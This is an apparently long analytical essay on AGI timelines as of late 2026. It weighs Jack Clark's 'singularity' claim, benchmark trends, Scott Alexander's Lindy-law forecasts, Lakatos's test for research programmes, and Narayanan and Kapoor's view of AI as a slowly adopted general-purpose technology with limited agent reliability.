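On 17 October 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank in Bangkok. He told the economists and officials there that "the singularity is here", according to the text he published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). The writer Vernor Vinge used the word in 1993 for the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and old models of the world stop working. Clark has a commercial interest in the claim, as do the other developers who make it. When he spoke, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026).

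Much of his evidence comes from test scores. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions on subjects from chemistry to classical literature, came out in January 2025, when the best model scored 8%. By October 2026 the top score was 67.7%. On FrontierMath, a set of problems chosen by professional mathematicians, the best score rose from 2% in November 2024 to 94%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) adds that the model that scored 67.7% could use tools, and that the 94% covers 295 problems in a revised version of FrontierMath, without a separate top tier of 43. Almost any new test also starts with low scores that have room to rise, because test writers tend to pick questions that current models fail, though this doesn't explain a climb to 94%.

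Clark's best example is TheoPhysEval, a test for which physicists supplied 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra first scored in the high eighties. When the organisers looked into its mistakes, it insisted that several of the experts' answers were wrong. The experts then found subtle errors in their calculations, and the score rose to 49 out of 50. Suvrat Raju, one of the organisers, said he knew nobody who could solve a significant fraction of the problems without AI. The result counts against Chollet's comparison of LLMs with a student who has memorised past exam papers, because the problems were unpublished and some of the official answers were wrong. But the organisers also caution, according to EconoTimes, that success on assigned problems has not yet produced new AI-led advances in theoretical physics.

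Clark was most impressed that a single model does most of this work. A chess program from 1997 could not have helped a biologist, whereas one LLM can write software, solve physics problems and work on mathematics. He also argued that frontier science requires creativity, one of the last abilities he thought AI lacked. If a model is creative enough for science, he expects it to do well in many other areas, including AI research. That last step is the weakest part of the lecture, because somebody had already stated the physicists' question precisely, and most jobs don't begin with a precise question.

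Clark also disputes LeCun's argument about the physical world. The start-ups Elorian and Scale AI built a test called Humanity's Sixth Sense, with 522 questions about photographs and video clips, such as whether another book would fit on a shelf. People scored 93.1% and GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%. Clark wrote in his newsletter that many people had thought such questions would need a separate kind of world model, and that LLMs do surprisingly well without one. LeCun could say he predicted the 40-point gap. But two Chinese LLMs scored only about 26%, so the ability varies widely among LLMs. LeCun's case will get stronger if the best scores stay far below the human level while LLMs improve at everything else.

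### How long a trend lasts

People who expect AGI soon usually extend lines like these into the future. The standard objection is that exponential growth always flattens eventually, giving an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. The blogger Scott Alexander agrees in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026), but replies that we can't tell from this when growth will flatten.

He gives three cases in which forecasters kept expecting a trend to slow too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters did the same with the growth of solar power. In early 2026 a team at the Wharton business school fitted curves to data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete, and predicted a slowdown, but the next model beat their forecast. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasters were wrong, so they don't show how often predicted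 slowdowns arrive on time. They do show that an expert's feeling that a trend has gone on long enough is poor evidence that it will soon slow.

The best way to predict a bend is to understand what drives the trend. If nobody does, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, which says that a process will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Suppose that a process lasts $T$ years in all and that someone comes across it at a random moment, when it is $a$ years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, $a/T$, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The process ends within the next $t$ years if $T$ is at most $a+t$, which means that $a/T$ is at least $a/(a+t)$. So

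$$P(\text{it ends within } t \text{ years}) = 1-\frac{a}{a+t} = \frac{t}{a+t}.$$

Setting this to one half gives $t=a$. Alexander dates the period of rapid scaling from 2019, so $a=7$. The formula then gives an even chance that the trend lasts at least seven more years and a 22% chance that it ends within two.

But the formula can be applied to anything with a starting date. AI research began about 70 years ago and has not produced a generally accepted AGI. With $a=70$, the formula gives an even chance of waiting at least 70 more years and only a 25% chance of AGI within 23. Alexander could correctly answer that the years since 2019 have been nothing like the decades before, but then his forecast depends on what he knows about AI, and the formula adds little to it.

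Even if a trend continues, it may not lead to general intelligence. Exam scores cannot rise above 100%, and an agent that can work on a program for twice as long may be no better at clearing a table. The extrapolation argument is strongest for abilities that people already measure.

### If general intelligence needs a new paradigm

LeCun and Marcus think that AGI will need a new paradigm, meaning a method that differs from LLMs in some basic way. People often conclude that AGI must therefore be far off. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander (2026) accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, but disputes that this makes AGI distant.

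He treats AI methods as a family tree and asks where the branch leading to AGI would split from the branch leading to LLMs. He dates neural networks to the 1950s, networks with several layers to 1967, modern deep learning to 2010, and the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, to 2017. He also includes the training that turned LLMs into chatbots (2022) and long reasoning (2024). He expects AGI to use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning as well. So the new paradigm might have to be as important as the transformer, which is nine years old, or at most as important as deep learning, which is 16.

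He then applies Lindy's Law to the wait for the next advance of each size:

| Chance that the next advance comes within | As big as the transformer ($a=9$) | As big as deep learning ($a=16$) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 25% | 16% |
| 5 years | 36% | 24% |
| 10 years | 53% | 38% |
| 20 years | 69% | 56% |
| 50 years | 85% | 76% |

The median wait is $a$, so nine years in one case and 16 in the other. The chance that the next advance has arrived reaches 25% at $t=a/3$, which is three years or a little over five. Alexander points out that many people who think LLMs alone will lead to AGI expect it to take about that long. But even with $a=9$, the formula also gives a 10% chance that the next advance takes more than 81 years.

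These figures use only the time since the last advance and ignore how long earlier ones took. By Alexander's dates, 43 years passed between the advances of 1967 and 2010, then only seven before the transformer. Someone using the formula in 1983, 16 years after the 1967 advance, would have put the median date for the next one at 1999. Deep learning arrived 11 years later, in 2010. The formula would have given a 37% chance that the next advance would come in 2010 or later, so it didn't fail, but a formula that allows for such a wide range of outcomes is hard to disprove.

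The answer also depends on which advances count as new paradigms. If long reasoning was one, then $a$ is 2, and there is a 25% chance of another within eight months. If AGI needs something as fundamental as neural networks were in the 1950s, the chance reaches 25% only after about 23 years. People also judge the size of an advance in hindsight. In 2017 the transformer looked mainly like a better way to translate between languages, and ChatGPT, which is built on it, came five years later. The next paradigm may already be in a paper that few people have noticed, which would help Alexander's case.

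Finally, Alexander assumes that one new paradigm is enough. The critics propose a world model, learning that continues after release, and symbolic rules, and AGI could need more than one of these. Suppose it needs two advances, one after the other, and the wait for each follows the formula with $a=9$. The chance of reaching AGI within three years then falls from 25% to about 4%, and the median wait rises from nine years to about 28. If separate teams work on both advances from the start, the median wait is still about 22 years.

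Alexander gives reasons to expect a shorter wait than the formula implies. New ideas may get harder to find, but fields usually attract more researchers as they grow, and AI has attracted them at an unprecedented rate. AI systems may soon join them. He also argues that a new method would spread faster than the transformer did, since most of those five years went on scaling up and the data centres now exist. Existing data centres would help a method that learns from stored data more than they would help the kind of agent Sutton wants, which might have to learn by acting in the physical world, where extra chips don't make events happen faster.

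The percentages deserve little weight, but the basic point holds up. We can infer very little about when AGI will come from the claim that it needs a new paradigm, so people who use that claim to dismiss AGI for decades need a further argument. Alexander's point is also an odd defence of LLMs. If LeCun's method replaced them and reached AGI in five years, Alexander would be right about the date even though LLMs had been a dead end, as LeCun argues.

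### When the old method stops working

Alexander's second argument is that, in the past, new paradigms have let scaling continue after old ones stopped improving with scale. LLMs still get better with scale, so the leading laboratories have no reason to risk much on anything else. If LLMs stall, he expects the laboratories to spend a few months trying existing proposals until one works. Progress would then resume from where LLMs left off, so on this view extending today's trend is a good forecast even if LLMs never become general.

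The best evidence for this is the switch to reinforcement learning in 2025, which happened without a long pause. There are also many proposals. Besides LeCun's AMI and Sutton's Oak Lab, the Stanford professors Yejin Choi and Carlos Guestrin have raised $110 million for Noeri, a company aiming to build models that keep learning after release, as Clark reports.

But the change in 2025 was from one way of training an LLM to another. Replacing LLMs would be a bigger step, and the long gap between 1967 and 2010 suggests that such steps can take decades. Alexander's side has a decent answer from the Bitter Lesson. For much of that time neural networks lacked enough computation, and there is now plenty.

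Sometimes a technology stalls and no successor replaces it. A graph in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows each type of engine taking over from the last until the airspeed record stuck at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, because nobody wanted to pay for anything faster. Investors are eager to pay for better AI at present, but many of them are paying because LLMs keep improving. A stall could drive them away just when the laboratories needed money to try something new, which makes Alexander's "few months" look optimistic.

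### What would change their minds

Alexander is less certain than his titles suggest. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, so another few years without AGI would hardly refute him.

He does name developments that would make him expect it later. AI might stop improving, perhaps because there is less training data from people at the top of their fields than from everyone else. It might turn out to need real continual learning, which written notes could not replace. Or a shortage of computing power, which he expects around 2028, could slow progress more than he now thinks. Patel already agrees with Sutton that AI with human-level intelligence must learn on the job. If the laboratories spent years trying to add this ability to LLMs and failed, Patel and Alexander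 would both have a reason to change their minds.

In May 2026, Clark predicted that people and AI together would make a Nobel-level breakthrough within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026). He expected companies run by AI to be earning millions within 18 months and two-legged robots to be helping workers within two years. He also thought that by the end of 2028 AI might be able to develop its own successors.

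In October Clark decided that 2027 was more likely for that last step, known as recursive self-improvement. He had earlier named creativity as a key ability that AI had yet to show in a major way. He changed his mind because of AI's success in mathematics and a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 did better than experts at designing and interpreting AI experiments, at about a thirtieth of the cost. By the same reasoning, he should choose a later date if AI research does not speed up as he expects. The prediction about robots, which can be checked in May 2028, is the most useful one for the dispute with LeCun, but a successful robot would settle that dispute only if an LLM did most of the thinking.

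## The case that this is a long research programme

Andrew Ng doesn't believe that LLMs will reach AGI in a few years, but he also disagrees with people who call them good only for demonstrations. In his letter *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, he explains that LLMs are more general than earlier systems, which could predict house prices or play one game, because they trained on the public web, which covers nearly every topic. But the laboratories have used nearly all of the open web, and progress has become laborious. To improve a model in one programming language or one niche of medicine, researchers may have to find or generate data for that niche, then clean and paraphrase it. For a skill such as using a web browser, they build simulated environments where the model repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks.

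A typical person has read and practised far less than a large language model, yet can handle a wider range of tasks, and Ng says nobody fully understands how. He expects piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress, and advises planning for "many more years of hard work" whether or not a breakthrough comes.

Ng disagrees with LeCun that researchers need to abandon LLMs, but unlike Clark, he sees a lot left to solve. Some of it has no known solution, so nobody can say how long it will take. One objection is that AI agents could do much of the piecemeal work, since cleaning data and writing practice environments are mostly programming. That should help most where software can generate the data, and much less in nursing or negotiation, where somebody has to collect it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, reports that people who expect progress to take a long time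 often argue that AI could automate AI research and still get stuck for lack of data from other fields. He finds the argument plausible but says he hasn't thought about it nearly enough.

### Wide error bars

Nicholas Carlini, a machine learning security researcher, thinks people on both sides are too sure of themselves. In March 2025, a week before he joined Anthropic, he wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025) that he wouldn't be surprised if LLMs did most or all economically useful cognitive tasks better than experts within three to five years. He also wouldn't be surprised if they only became cheaper and somewhat better. He expected something in between.

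In talks from about 2018 to 2021, he treated language models as toys and was fairly sure, wrongly, that predicting the next token could not keep a text coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He now thinks that most claims about a fundamental limit are similar guesses, unsupported by any physical law like those that stop a tower or a balloon from reaching the moon. So he asks doubters to name in advance something they think a model won't be able to do, and to change their minds if a model does it.

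Carlini suggested four possible barriers: LLMs can't learn from a few examples, can't produce anything better than their training data, can't reason more than a fixed number of steps ahead, and can't create new knowledge. By his account, models had already partly overcome the first three. For instance, LLMs trained on chess games between weak players can play better than any of those players. He thought new knowledge might be the last barrier, but said it was hard to define because most new ideas apply old ones to different problems. LLMs have since created new knowledge, at least in mathematics, with the proofs of 2026.

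His case for a plateau was mostly about money. The most expensive training run cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and tens of millions five years later, and growth like that lasts only while investors keep paying. He expected a plateau to bring more releases like GPT-4.5, which he judged only slightly better than GPT-4 on benchmarks. The plateau hasn't come so far. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) revisited his own forecast from the same month, that pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and agent software would all keep working through 2028. In October 2026 all four were still working, and progress had been faster than his numerical predictions.

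Carlini also invited sceptics to write down tasks that people find trivial but no model would soon solve, and gave LLMs a 70% chance of solving them within a year or two. The photograph and video questions in Humanity's Sixth Sense seem a decent example of such tasks, since GPT-6 Astra is still far behind people on them.

### Karpathy's decade

In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Karpathy said that the remaining problems were tractable but difficult, and that "it just feels like a decade to me". His standard was whether you would give an agent the work you give an intern, and he wouldn't.

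He had just written nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that builds a simple version of ChatGPT from start to finish, and coding agents had been little help. For example, he had written his own routine for keeping eight processors in step, and the models kept trying to replace it with the standard one used in most code on the internet. He doubted that AI would soon speed up its own development, because building better AI means writing code that nobody has written before. He told Patel that this was one reason his timeline was longer than other people's.

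This reason did not last long. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, Karpathy wrote about 80% of his code by hand in November 2025 and left about 80% to agents in December. The agents still made mistakes, but these were now like a hasty junior developer's, such as building on a wrong assumption or writing 1,000 lines where 100 would do. In May 2026 he joined Anthropic to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research, as Axios reported in *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

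The reversal does not resolve his other complaints, especially the one about memory. But the estimate of a decade was an intuition, and one of the reasons for it no longer held after about two months.

### Sutskever's missing principle

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he wondered how a model can pass very hard tests and still introduce a new bug when asked to fix one. When the user complains, the model brings back the original bug. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. He said you would expect the second to have the better career, and that LLMs are more like the first. Laboratories also choose practice tasks with the tests they will report in mind, so scores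 can rise faster than usefulness.

Sutskever argues that people have a better way of learning than LLMs do, and that machines could have it too. He accepts that evolution gave people a head start in vision and movement. But our ancestors did no programming and hardly any mathematics, and people still learn both from far less data than LLMs need. His conclusion seems right, but it doesn't follow that machines need this better way of learning. A wasteful method can reach the same level with enough data and computing power, and in much of mathematics it now has.

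Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. He called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said research was now the bottleneck again, because even 100 times more scale would not transform everything. Some people took this to mean that LLMs were about to stall. Days later he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, according to an update in The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025).

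In July 2026 Nvidia bought a stake in SSI, which plans to have ten times as much computing power within 12 months (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Sutskever said that SSI now had research worth scaling up, Yu Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Huxiu. According to Bu Shuqing of Wallstreetcn, he said the research concerned overlooked aspects of how the brain works. SSI has published almost nothing, so outsiders can't judge the research. Nvidia saw it before investing, but also has a commercial interest because it sells the chips.

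### The missing abilities at the end of 2026

These writers' main complaint is that LLMs don't learn after release. Karpathy compares an LLM's context window, the text it has in front of it, to what a person remembers of the current day. During sleep, he says, some process moves the useful part into long-term memory, and LLMs have no such step. Patel quantified the difference for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. It was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so its parameters have room for about 0.07 bits per token, while each token in its context window takes up 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times as much. The model can therefore use the text in its context window in detail, but it retains much less detail from its training text and nothing from yesterday's conversation unless somebody saves it. Oak Lab and Noeri have started work on a remedy, but in late 2026 LLMs in ordinary use still relied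 on notes.

Learning from little data has improved more. OpenAI's o3 needed fewer than four examples for each ARC-AGI puzzle it solved, though at great expense, and later models have solved harder ones, but the puzzles are small. In November 2026 the AI researcher Ege Erdil was still predicting that, in 2027, AI would be able to beat any video game on the Steam store. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) gives his median date for full automation as 2040, so he has seen the year's results and still expects it to take a long time. He nevertheless sees about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029.

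The difficulty of making agents reliable is another reason to expect a long programme. Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving for five years and describes it as a "march of nines", in which getting from 90% to 99% takes as much work as getting to 90% did, and so does each nine after that. He thinks his team got through two or three nines in those five years. At that rate, an agent that works 90% of the time would need another seven to ten years to reach 99.999%. Karpathy didn't do this calculation, but the result is close to his estimate of a decade. It assumes that software improves at the pace of cars, which is doubtful because testing a new version of software doesn't require building a vehicle.

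Agents have become able to do longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a person five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had the same success rate at tasks of about 12 hours, though that estimate has a very wide margin of error. But a 50% success rate is below even "one nine" of reliability, which is 90%. If failures occurred at a constant rate, a model that succeeded at half of its 12-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. Real failures cluster, so the true figure could be quite different.

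### Lakatos's test

Calling LLMs a research programme draws on an idea that the philosopher Imre Lakatos developed in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He thought that scientists rarely drop a theory because one observation contradicts it, and that they are often right to keep it.

A programme in his sense has a "hard core", which its supporters refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which they change when something goes wrong. Newton's core was his three laws of motion and his law of gravitation. The belt included assumptions about how many planets there are and how the atmosphere bends light. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept the laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where to look, and in 1846 they found Neptune.

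All researchers revise their theories to deal with failures, so revision is not itself a fault. Lakatos asked whether a revision predicts something new, preferably something that rival theories would make unlikely, and whether the prediction comes true. He called a programme progressive if this keeps happening, and degenerating if its supporters only explain failures after the event. His favourite example of a degenerating programme was Marxism, whose followers had predicted revolution in the most industrialised countries and found reasons afterwards why it had come in Russia.

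Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, applied the test to symbolic AI in his introduction to the 1992 edition of *What Computers Still Can't Do*. In symbolic AI, programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to reason with. This approach had early, impressive results in small artificial worlds, such as a table with a few coloured blocks. Outside them it kept failing because the programs lacked common sense, the everyday knowledge that people share without writing it down. Researchers usually responded by adding more of that knowledge by hand. Dreyfus called symbolic AI a degenerating programme, and few people would now disagree.

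Ng's description of LLM training is uncomfortably close to this. A laboratory that prepares data for one niche after another is working much like the symbolic programmers who typed in facts about restaurants and then about birthday parties. But an LLM also gets better at some things nobody prepared it for, and the verdict depends heavily on how large that difference is.

### Progressive or degenerating?

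Scaling laws are the best evidence that work on LLMs is progressive. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that the loss $L$, the quantity that pretraining reduces, falls with the computing power $C$ used in training roughly as

$$L(C)\approx\left(\frac{C_0}{C}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha\approx 0.05,$$

where $C_0$ is a constant. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05}\approx 0.89$, a cut of about 11%. For GPT-4, OpenAI fitted a curve of this general kind to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and it predicted the large model's final loss accurately. This is a prediction in Lakatos's sense, made in advance and about a case well beyond the data, at a time when many researchers expected the gains to run out.

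But the law predicts a model's loss, not whether the model can debug a program or plan a holiday. GPT-4.5 showed that a great deal of extra computing power can produce little improvement that users notice. Predictions about abilities have a more mixed record. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the scenario they had published in 2025 and found measurable progress running at about 65% of the pace they had predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They were right about the direction but too optimistic about the speed, whereas Todd was too cautious.

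A critic can describe this history as a series of repairs to known weaknesses, like the extra rules that symbolic programmers added. LLMs were bad at arithmetic, so developers gave them calculators. They were also bad at multi-step problems, so developers trained them on those, and they made up proofs, so developers added proof checkers.

The charge of patching fits the calculator best. A proof checker only tests proofs, so it doesn't explain how a model proved something that no mathematician had. Karpathy told Patel that reasoning training is a terrible way to learn, because if three attempts out of a hundred reach the right answer, training strengthens every step in those three, including the wrong turns. Developers wanted it to improve mathematics and code, so it would be a patch if it had improved nothing else. Sutskever's analogy of the two students suggests that the gains do stay close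 to the practice tasks. But GPT-6 Astra found errors in the official answers to unpublished physics problems, which looks like a new result rather than a patch.

Whether these additions are patches also depends on what the core is, and people who argue about LLMs seldom say.

| What stays fixed | What researchers may change | Verdict by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by predicting text | Amount of data, size of model, computing power | Progressive until about 2024, but the main gains of 2025 came from outside the core |
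| The transformer | The above, plus reinforcement learning, tools and images | Progressive, with little progress on learning after release |
| Large neural networks that learn by gradient descent | Almost everything, including the transformer | Progressive since 2012, whether or not LLMs lead to AGI |

Karpathy expects gradient descent, which adjusts each parameter a little in the direction that reduces the error, to outlast the rest of today's methods. He told Patel that in ten years AI will probably still be a giant neural network trained this way. He once rebuilt a network that LeCun published in 1989 and found that 33 years of better algorithms halved its error, while further gains needed more data and computing power. Sutskever seems to share his confidence in deep learning. When Patel suggested that one of Sutskever's ideas might be hard to learn, Sutskever answered that it was "nothing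 deep learning can't do".

If the core is defined this broadly, LeCun's world models and Sutton's agents belong to the same programme as ChatGPT, and only someone like Marcus, who wants built-in symbols, is clearly proposing a different one. LeCun is right, though, that text prediction has needed additions to make up for its shortcomings, if the core is text prediction alone. So a person can consistently call deep learning a great success and LLMs a dead end. But the broad definition has the same drawback as a loose definition of "LLM", because hardly any failure could count against it.

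### The trouble with hindsight

Thirteen years after astronomers found Neptune, they tried the same idea on Mercury, which also strayed from its predicted path. They attributed this to another unknown planet, which they named Vulcan. There was no such planet, and Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a different theory of gravity. In 1859, adding Vulcan looked as good a patch as adding Neptune, and nobody could have used Lakatos's test to tell which one would work.

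For neural networks, the test would have been wrong in the other direction. Around 1975, research on them had produced few new results for years and had lost most of its supporters, so a fair judge might well have called it degenerating. The research was short of data and computing power, but nobody could be sure of that until both became available.

Lakatos accepted that a programme can recover after a long bad spell and that a scientist may reasonably stay with it. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a test that allows both staying and leaving is no help in deciding between them. Lakatos answered that people may back a losing programme, provided they publicly admit its record.

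That modest rule also applies to the middle view. Sutskever says that today's models lack a principle needed to learn as people do. If ordinary LLMs learn to do a new job from a few weeks of notes and corrections, he will have been wrong. SSI should have its tenfold increase in computing power by July 2027, and he will then have much less reason to keep his alternative private.

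## The case that AI is a general-purpose technology with slow effects

Clark, Karpathy and Sutskever disagree about how soon the laboratories will reach general intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think the timing matters less than most people assume, because the slow part begins after the laboratories have finished. They argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025.

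Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they think AI could matter as much as the industrial revolution, though many readers took "normal" to mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a new species, whose arrival would make earlier technologies useless as a guide. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that they would ideally have called the original essay "AI as Technology", but doubted that this title would get the point across.

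Narayanan and Kapoor don't think normal technologies have predictable effects, either. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, described what AI would be like in 2026. They consider his forecasts of the technology eerily accurate, but his forecasts of its social effects mostly got the direction wrong, as he has conceded.

Their claim has three parts: a description of today's AI, a prediction, and a recommendation to treat AI as a tool that people can and should control. They call the prediction their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. It covers a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and they don't try to predict beyond that. They argue that someone at the start of the industrial revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers.

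### From the laboratory to the workplace

A new AI method affects the economy only after somebody builds a product with it, people start using the product and organisations rearrange their work around it. Each stage limits how quickly this can happen, so faster research does little if a later stage is slow. Narayanan applied this argument to software engineering in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul on 9 July.

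| Stage | In software engineering | Progress by July 2026, according to Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | LLMs get better at writing code | Rapid |
| Products | Coding agents turn that ability into a usable tool | Already influential |
| Early adoption | Programmers learn to direct agents, at first casually and then with more care | Under way |
| Adaptation | Companies, jobs and perhaps the whole industry reorganise | Hardly begun, and likely to take decades |

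He could only speculate about the last stage. If agents can write huge programs without filling them with bugs, each team might commission its own software, and software companies might disappear. He expects this to take decades, mainly because factory owners needed about 40 years to learn how to lay out a factory around electric power.

Narayanan also gave a reason that doesn't depend on history. He divides software work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering something that the company can answer for. Agents speed up the writing, which was perhaps a third of the work. If a share $q$ of a job becomes $k$ times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

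$$S=\frac{1}{(1-q)+q/k}.$$

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. With $q=1/3$, an agent that writes code ten times faster makes the whole job only 1.43 times faster, and one that writes it instantly makes it 1.5 times faster. This explains how programmers can be amazed by their tools while still having a full week of work.

But the result depends heavily on $q$. An agent that could also question the client, run the tests and maintain the program might cover 90% of the job. If it did all that ten times faster, the whole job would go more than five times faster. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering are growing as a share of the work, because people can now build more and have more to check. He may be right for now, but how much of the deciding and delivering agents will take over depends on what AI can do, and we can't learn that from the history of electricity.

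Narayanan supports the argument with jobs that were predicted to disappear but haven't. About a decade ago Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that radiologists would be all but extinct in five years, yet their numbers have grown. Machine translation was close to human quality nearly ten years ago, and the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Both are decent examples of a capability arriving long before its expected effect. However, Narayanan chose them, and a stable number of translators doesn't show that their pay or working conditions held up.

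### Capability and reliability

The people who use AI at work complain most often that it is unreliable, and Narayanan's team wondered whether they had noticed something that ordinary benchmarks miss. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test in which an agent browses the web, handles files and reasons over several steps. They added 26 tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent works for an airline's customer service and can change bookings or issue refunds. (τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but 24 of them contained errors.)

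Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data and made tools fail at random 20% of the time. They computed twelve measures of whether an agent behaves the same way each time, handles changes, identifies when it has probably failed, and avoids serious harm. They left harm out of the overall score because a rare disaster would barely affect an average.

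Narayanan told the audience in Seoul that accuracy had risen sharply over these 24 months, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Most agents coped well when a tool broke, but rewording an instruction could still make many of them perform worse. Newer models estimated more realistically how often they were right. On GAIA, though, they were no better at identifying which answers were wrong, and some of the latest were worse.

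The measure of consistency shows why this matters to an employer. If $p_t$ is an agent's success rate on task $t$, its consistency over $T$ tasks is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t-1)^2.$$

Ordinary benchmarks give the same mark to two agents that are both 70% accurate, even if one is much more consistent than the other. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks and always fails at the rest, its consistency score is 1, and a company can give it the tasks it is good at. An agent with a 70% chance of success on every task has a consistency score of 0.16, and somebody has to check everything it does.

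The formula also scores steady failure as highly as steady success. An agent with a 20% chance of success on every task and one with an 80% chance both score 0.36. So agents can fail much less often than they did in 2024 while their consistency stays flat. The remaining failures are still hard to predict, which matters much more when nobody is checking the work. The study also used only two sets of tasks, which cover a small part of working life, and its newest models came out before GPT-6 Astra.

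Narayanan drew a practical rule from these results that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: general purpose, high-stakes work and freedom from supervision. For example, a general-purpose agent that issues large refunds needs a person to supervise it. He therefore expects agents that work alongside people to do better than agents that replace them, at least until reliability improves.

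### STABL's chart

On 10 November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a non-profit research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). Its founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), describes advanced AI as a transformative general-purpose technology but argues that human and organisational change will limit its effects more than capabilities will. It also calls for serious reform of institutions and for a society that can withstand harm from AI, instead of relying on well-behaved models alone.

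Kapoor and colleagues put this on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis is how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis is how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects. At the top left are people who expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles, including many heads of AI companies. They also put some of the industry's fiercest critics there, because those critics focus on slowing down the models. At the bottom right are people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL puts itself at the top right, taking both the potential and the obstacles seriously.

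In medicine, someone at the top left might expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease quickly. Someone at the bottom right would answer that clinical trials take years. STABL accepts that trials are slow but considers how to speed them up, for instance by testing more drugs in computer simulations.

The chart's axes make STABL's position look better, because hardly anyone admits to not taking something seriously. The statement's example of the top-left view is a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI will compress a century of progress into a few years. His essay also discusses clinical trials, slow experiments and human institutions at some length. He expects people with very capable AI to overcome these obstacles sooner than STABL does, a difference the chart doesn't measure.

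### A technology that does its own research

The main objection to this argument is that AI may soon do the research that produces better AI. For decades, computers have helped engineers design better computers, but the engineers did most of the thinking. If AI takes over that thinking, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to AI's effects.

Suppose that AI has doubled the pace of AI research, and that the pace doubles again whenever the models gain what used to be two years of progress. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. But if each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, each takes a year, and progress is still very fast but never explodes. A single measurement of the present pace can't distinguish these cases.

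METR has made the most thorough attempt at that measurement. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

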